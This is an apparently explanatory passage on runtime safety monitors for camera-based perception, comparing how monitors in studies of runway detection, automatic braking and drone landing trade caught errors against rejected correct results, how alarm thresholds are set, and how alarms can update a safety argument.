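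The **conditions monitor** compares the aircraft's position and attitude with these limits. A real aircraft would get these measurements from satellite navigation and inertial sensors. The monitor doesn't use the image, so it can't detect fog, even though fog is also outside the design domain.

The **image monitor** computes the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges of each image. It fits a curve to each property over the training images and rejects a new image if any property is more extreme than a chosen quantile, such as 1 per cent.

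The **detector monitor** reads the logits for each box the detector outputs. Dario and colleagues call it a grey-box method because it can read the detector's internal values but cannot modify or retrain the detector. Engineers collect the logits of correct detections on the training images, group similar ones and record the range of values in each group. During operation, the monitor rejects any detection whose logits lie outside all these ranges.

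Dario and colleagues classify a monitor by what it observes. They count any monitor that uses a network's activations or outputs as a monitor of the model, even if its inventors called it an out-of-distribution detector. An alarm from such a monitor could mean that the image is unusual or that the network made an error on an ordinary one. By this rule, SelfOracle monitors the image, while MC-Dropout, deep ensembles and TRIM monitor the model.

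### A perfect detector of unfamiliar images still misses errors

Guérin and colleagues give a precise target for a monitor of errors. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one, the *model scope* is the set of inputs that the model gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An ideal monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The set changes whenever engineers retrain the model, whereas an image's familiarity depends only on the training data.

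There is also no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. One of their networks classified 93.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Brightening the photographs by a factor of 2 reduced its accuracy to 80.4 per cent, and brightening them by a factor of 3 reduced it to 55.2 per cent. It is a matter of opinion where in this series the photographs become unfamiliar.

Suppose a monitor recognises every photograph brightened by a factor of 3, and engineers test it on 10,000 originals and a brightened copy of each. It detects unfamiliar images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. It stops the 4,480 errors on the brightened copies but misses the 630 on the originals, so it catches 88 per cent of all errors. It also rejects 5,520 correct answers, which make up more than half of its rejections.

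Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect monitors of this kind for 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data. In some combinations, the unfamiliar images showed classes that the network had not been trained on, so all its answers on those images were wrong. Even there, the monitors caught a median of less than 93 per cent of errors, and the median was lower for altered images and deliberate attacks.

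They also concluded that a monitor should be fitted only to the training images that the model gets right. Engineers usually include the few that it gets wrong, but leaving those out raised the average recall of a range-based monitor from 75 to 77 per cent, with precision still at about 68 per cent. Dario and colleagues did the same in the landing study.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

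The landing study judges each monitor by three shares of all *n* images:

$$\mathrm{SG} = \frac{\text{errors rejected}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{RH} = \frac{\text{errors accepted}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{AC} = \frac{\text{correct results rejected}}{n}$$

SG is the *safety gain*, RH the *residual hazard* and AC the *availability cost*. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the error rate of the unmonitored model.

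For example, suppose a model processes 10,000 frames and is wrong on 400 of them. A monitor catches 80 per cent of the errors and rejects 5 per cent of the good frames:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Correct | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The safety gain is 3.2 per cent, the residual hazard 0.8 per cent and the availability cost 4.8 per cent. Although only 40 per cent of the rejections are right, the monitor reduces the error rate among accepted frames from 4 per cent to about 0.9 per cent (80 of 9,200). It is therefore very useful if the system can do without the rejected frames. A monitor that rejected 800 frames at random would catch only about 32 errors and leave the error rate at 4 per cent.

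Whether the system can do without the good frames the monitor rejects depends on the fallback. At 20 frames a second, this monitor rejects a good frame about once a second. That hardly matters if the aircraft can wait for the next image, but if it abandoned the approach after every rejection, it would never land.

### Results on 79 new runways

The table shows the landing results as percentages of all images. The last two columns follow from the published figures.

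| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| Image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| Detector | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 18.1 |
| Conditions and detector | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27.7 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 40.8 | 17.7 |

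(The error rate of 20.2 per cent is probably slightly too low. Each image contains one runway, and the reported recall of 78.1 per cent means that the detector missed 21.9 per cent of them.)

Together, the three monitors stopped about half of the errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of the images to do so, and the error rate among the rest fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. The conditions and image monitors did little better than random rejection. The detector monitor was clearly better, since 38 per cent of the images it rejected were errors.

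Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. However, three independent monitors with the same individual detection rates would together catch 51 per cent of the errors, slightly more than the 48 per cent that the real ones caught. Even monitors that rejected images at random would show this kind of complementarity.

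These numbers somewhat understate the value of the conditions monitor. It uses simple, verifiable rules to enforce the limits within which engineers have evidence that the system works. If an aircraft is outside the landing cone, rejecting the image may be right even when the detector has found the runway.

In a further experiment, they altered the test images in five ways at three strengths. Four of the fifteen combinations show the range of outcomes:

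| Alteration | Detector's error rate | Errors caught by image monitor | Correct results rejected by image monitor | Errors caught by detector monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% |
| Strongest noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Slight defocus blur | 25% | 30% | 35% | 22% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |

In five of the fifteen conditions, the image monitor left no residual hazard because it rejected every image. This had the same effect as switching off the detector. Under slight defocus blur and medium frosted blur, it rejected a larger share of the correct results than of the errors, so the accepted images had a higher error rate than a random selection would.

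Dario and colleagues consider heavy rejection acceptable because such images are rare. This is reasonable for fog, since the system is not designed to land in it. The detector monitor's failure in strong noise is more worrying. It probably fails because it checks only the boxes that the detector outputs, so if noise hides the runway and the detector outputs no box, there are no logits to check.

The researchers themselves say that the monitors leave too little availability for use in a safety-critical system.

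### From rejected frames to prevented accidents

The landing study treats each image separately, so it does not show whether the aircraft would have landed safely. The three measures originally covered such outcomes. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define them through two *returns*, which add up everything that follows from a prediction. The safety return Rˢ falls when people come to harm, and the mission return Rᴹ grows as the system does its job. For a model *f*, a monitor *m* and a perfect model *f*\*, averaged over inputs,

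$$\mathrm{SG} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\bigr], \quad \mathrm{RH} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\bigr], \quad \mathrm{AC} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\bigr]$$

These formulas reduce to the shares in the landing study if every error lowers safety by one unit and every rejected correct result lowers mission performance by one unit.

Guerin and colleagues show how much this simplification can hide. In the CARLA simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with an automatic braking system. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast fell too low or if boxes appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with different image faults and scored the same monitor in two ways:

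| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Frame by frame, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with an availability cost of only 0.065, or about one false alarm in 15 frames on average. In the simulated drives, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80 per cent. The loss was so large because any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, and each run lasted 220 frames. The accident figures correspond to about four collisions prevented and four not, so the exact share is very uncertain.

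A false alarm can also be dangerous. The same paper tested a monitor for drones that must make an emergency landing in a city. If the monitor rejects every landing zone, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is. Judged by how well it rejected unsafe zones, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. Judged by where the drone would come down, it had a safety gain of only 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212, because it sometimes rejected the only good place to land.

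### Thresholds chosen without failures

Engineers usually have to set an alarm threshold before they have seen any failures, but researchers often avoid this constraint. For each monitor that needed a threshold, Guérin and colleagues chose the one with the best F1 score. Computing that score requires knowing which answers are wrong.

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets with unknown classes, noise, bad weather, sensor failures and deliberate attacks. One monitor used the input image, one the classifier's activations and one its softmax outputs. The researchers set the monitors' thresholds using only familiar images. Overall, the monitors were about as accurate as guessing.

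The choice of threshold explains part of this. The image monitor measures reconstruction error, and its threshold for each class was the average error on that class's training images. If errors are spread evenly around their average, half of familiar images exceed it. The false alarm rate in the tests with unknown classes was between 50 and 63 per cent.

The alarm threshold for ODIN, the output monitor, was the lowest confidence it produced on the training images, so almost no familiar image should have raised an alarm. Yet when the familiar data were German traffic signs and the unfamiliar data were Belgian ones, the false alarm rate was 99 per cent. When the unfamiliar data were everyday photographs with heavy snow added, the false alarm rate was only 8 per cent, but ODIN missed 81 per cent of the snowy images.

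ODIN's temperature setting may cause this instability. ODIN divides the logits by 1,000, which makes the class probabilities almost equal. With 43 classes of German sign, equal probabilities would each be 0.0233, and the threshold was 0.0237. A tiny difference between training and test images could therefore put nearly all the test images on the wrong side of the threshold.

Adding any of the monitors made the system worse on familiar images. The Matthews correlation of the traffic-sign classifier fell from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64 because the monitors rejected so many correct answers. The benchmark used a small, old type of network, and better thresholds would have changed the results. But its designers had no failures to work with, just like anyone about to put a new system into service.

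The landing study shows a milder form of the problem. The image monitor's limits cut off 1 per cent at each end of the range for each of the four image properties, so it should reject at most 8 per cent of images that resemble the training data. It rejected 18 per cent of the test images that the conditions monitor had accepted. Those images showed permitted approaches, so the likely cause is that 22 runways are too few to represent 79 others. Engineers could get a more realistic false alarm rate, still without needing examples of failures, by setting the limits with images of runways that they had not used to fit the curves.

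In their survey of safety monitors, Ferreira and colleagues attribute such results to a mismatch between what a monitor detects and what the system needs. They suggest using the system's hazard analysis to find where an error would be dangerous and building monitors for those situations. On an approach, for instance, there is time for many more images after an error 3 miles out, but not after one just before touchdown. A single threshold for the whole approach doesn't account for this difference.

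### After the alarm

Most studies of monitors do not examine what happens after the alarm. According to the survey, the usual fallback is to switch to a simpler controller that does not need the faulty component. Such a controller is hard to build for a camera-based system, so designers tend to have the system hand control to a person or brake. A handover is dangerous if the person has to react quickly, as is an emergency stop on a motorway.

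If the cause of the alarm is known, the system can sometimes repair the perception instead. Software can reduce haze, noise or water drops in an image, and a backup sensor can replace a broken one. A classifier that is uncertain between "car" and "truck" can report "vehicle", which may be enough for the planner. Similarly, the drone monitor analysed each candidate landing zone again at the camera's full resolution, because analysing the whole image that way would have taken too long.

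One practical reason to keep different monitors separate is that their alarms call for different responses. An alarm about the aircraft's position calls for correcting the flight path or starting a new approach, while an alarm about image noise calls for switching to another camera.

### Updating the safety argument

An alarm can also affect the case for letting the system operate. Before deployment, engineers write a *safety argument*, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. For example, they might claim that a detector finds enough of the objects that matter, and cite its recall in tests as evidence. Drift can make this evidence outdated while the written argument stays the same.

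Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to keep such claims current. *Subjective logic* describes a claim by belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against it,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

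Their example is a system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty below 0.001. The researchers then added uncertainty by hand because the test data might not be fully representative.

If new observations were just added to these counts, belief in the claim would change very slowly. Ten more failures would lower it only from 0.956 to 0.952. The proposed method instead summarises every ten frames as a new opinion and merges that with the claim, so uncertainty gradually shrinks. If some of the ten frames violated a safety limit, the method also moves part of the belief directly to disbelief. In simulated drives, belief dropped immediately after a violation and recovered slowly.

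The safety limit in the example is too loose for the claim, which was originally based on a recall of 96 per cent. A frame counts as a violation only if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones, so a frame in which it misses four of ten still strengthens the claim.

A single claim can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate opinion for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night. If the system assigns 80 per cent confidence to one combination and 20 per cent to another, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure for the first and 0.2 for the second.

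They tested this on how well a detector found people in BDD's road images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The expected recall is the belief plus half of the uncertainty. The overall figure is a poor guide to recall in fog, which accounts for only 22 of the 24,650 people. If those 22 cases are independent, the plausible range for recall in fog is roughly 10 to 44 per cent, well below the figure for clear days. Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as a situation with apparently adequate recall that mainly needs more testing, but their own numbers suggest that recall is worse than that.

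Separate opinions also let the system respond to one kind of drift without new labels. If the weather changes, the system can recalculate its overall recall from how often each situation now occurs. For example, if one person in ten appeared in fog at dawn or dusk and the others in clear daylight, the expected recall would fall from 0.65 to 0.61. This works only if the system recognises the situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned results from clear days to fog, the estimate for fog became too high.

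The recalculation also assumes that recall within each situation has not changed, which may be false if the lens is scratched or the camera is replaced. Updating the recall figures requires knowing which objects the detector missed. This information came from the simulator in the cone example and from labelled images in CUBICS, but a car on the road has neither. Herd and Heinemann suggest using drift monitors as a substitute and reassessing the affected claim when an alarm occurs. Since drift may be harmless, it would make sense for an alarm to raise the claim's uncertainty first, and for disbelief to rise only after people have labelled some of the new images and found errors.
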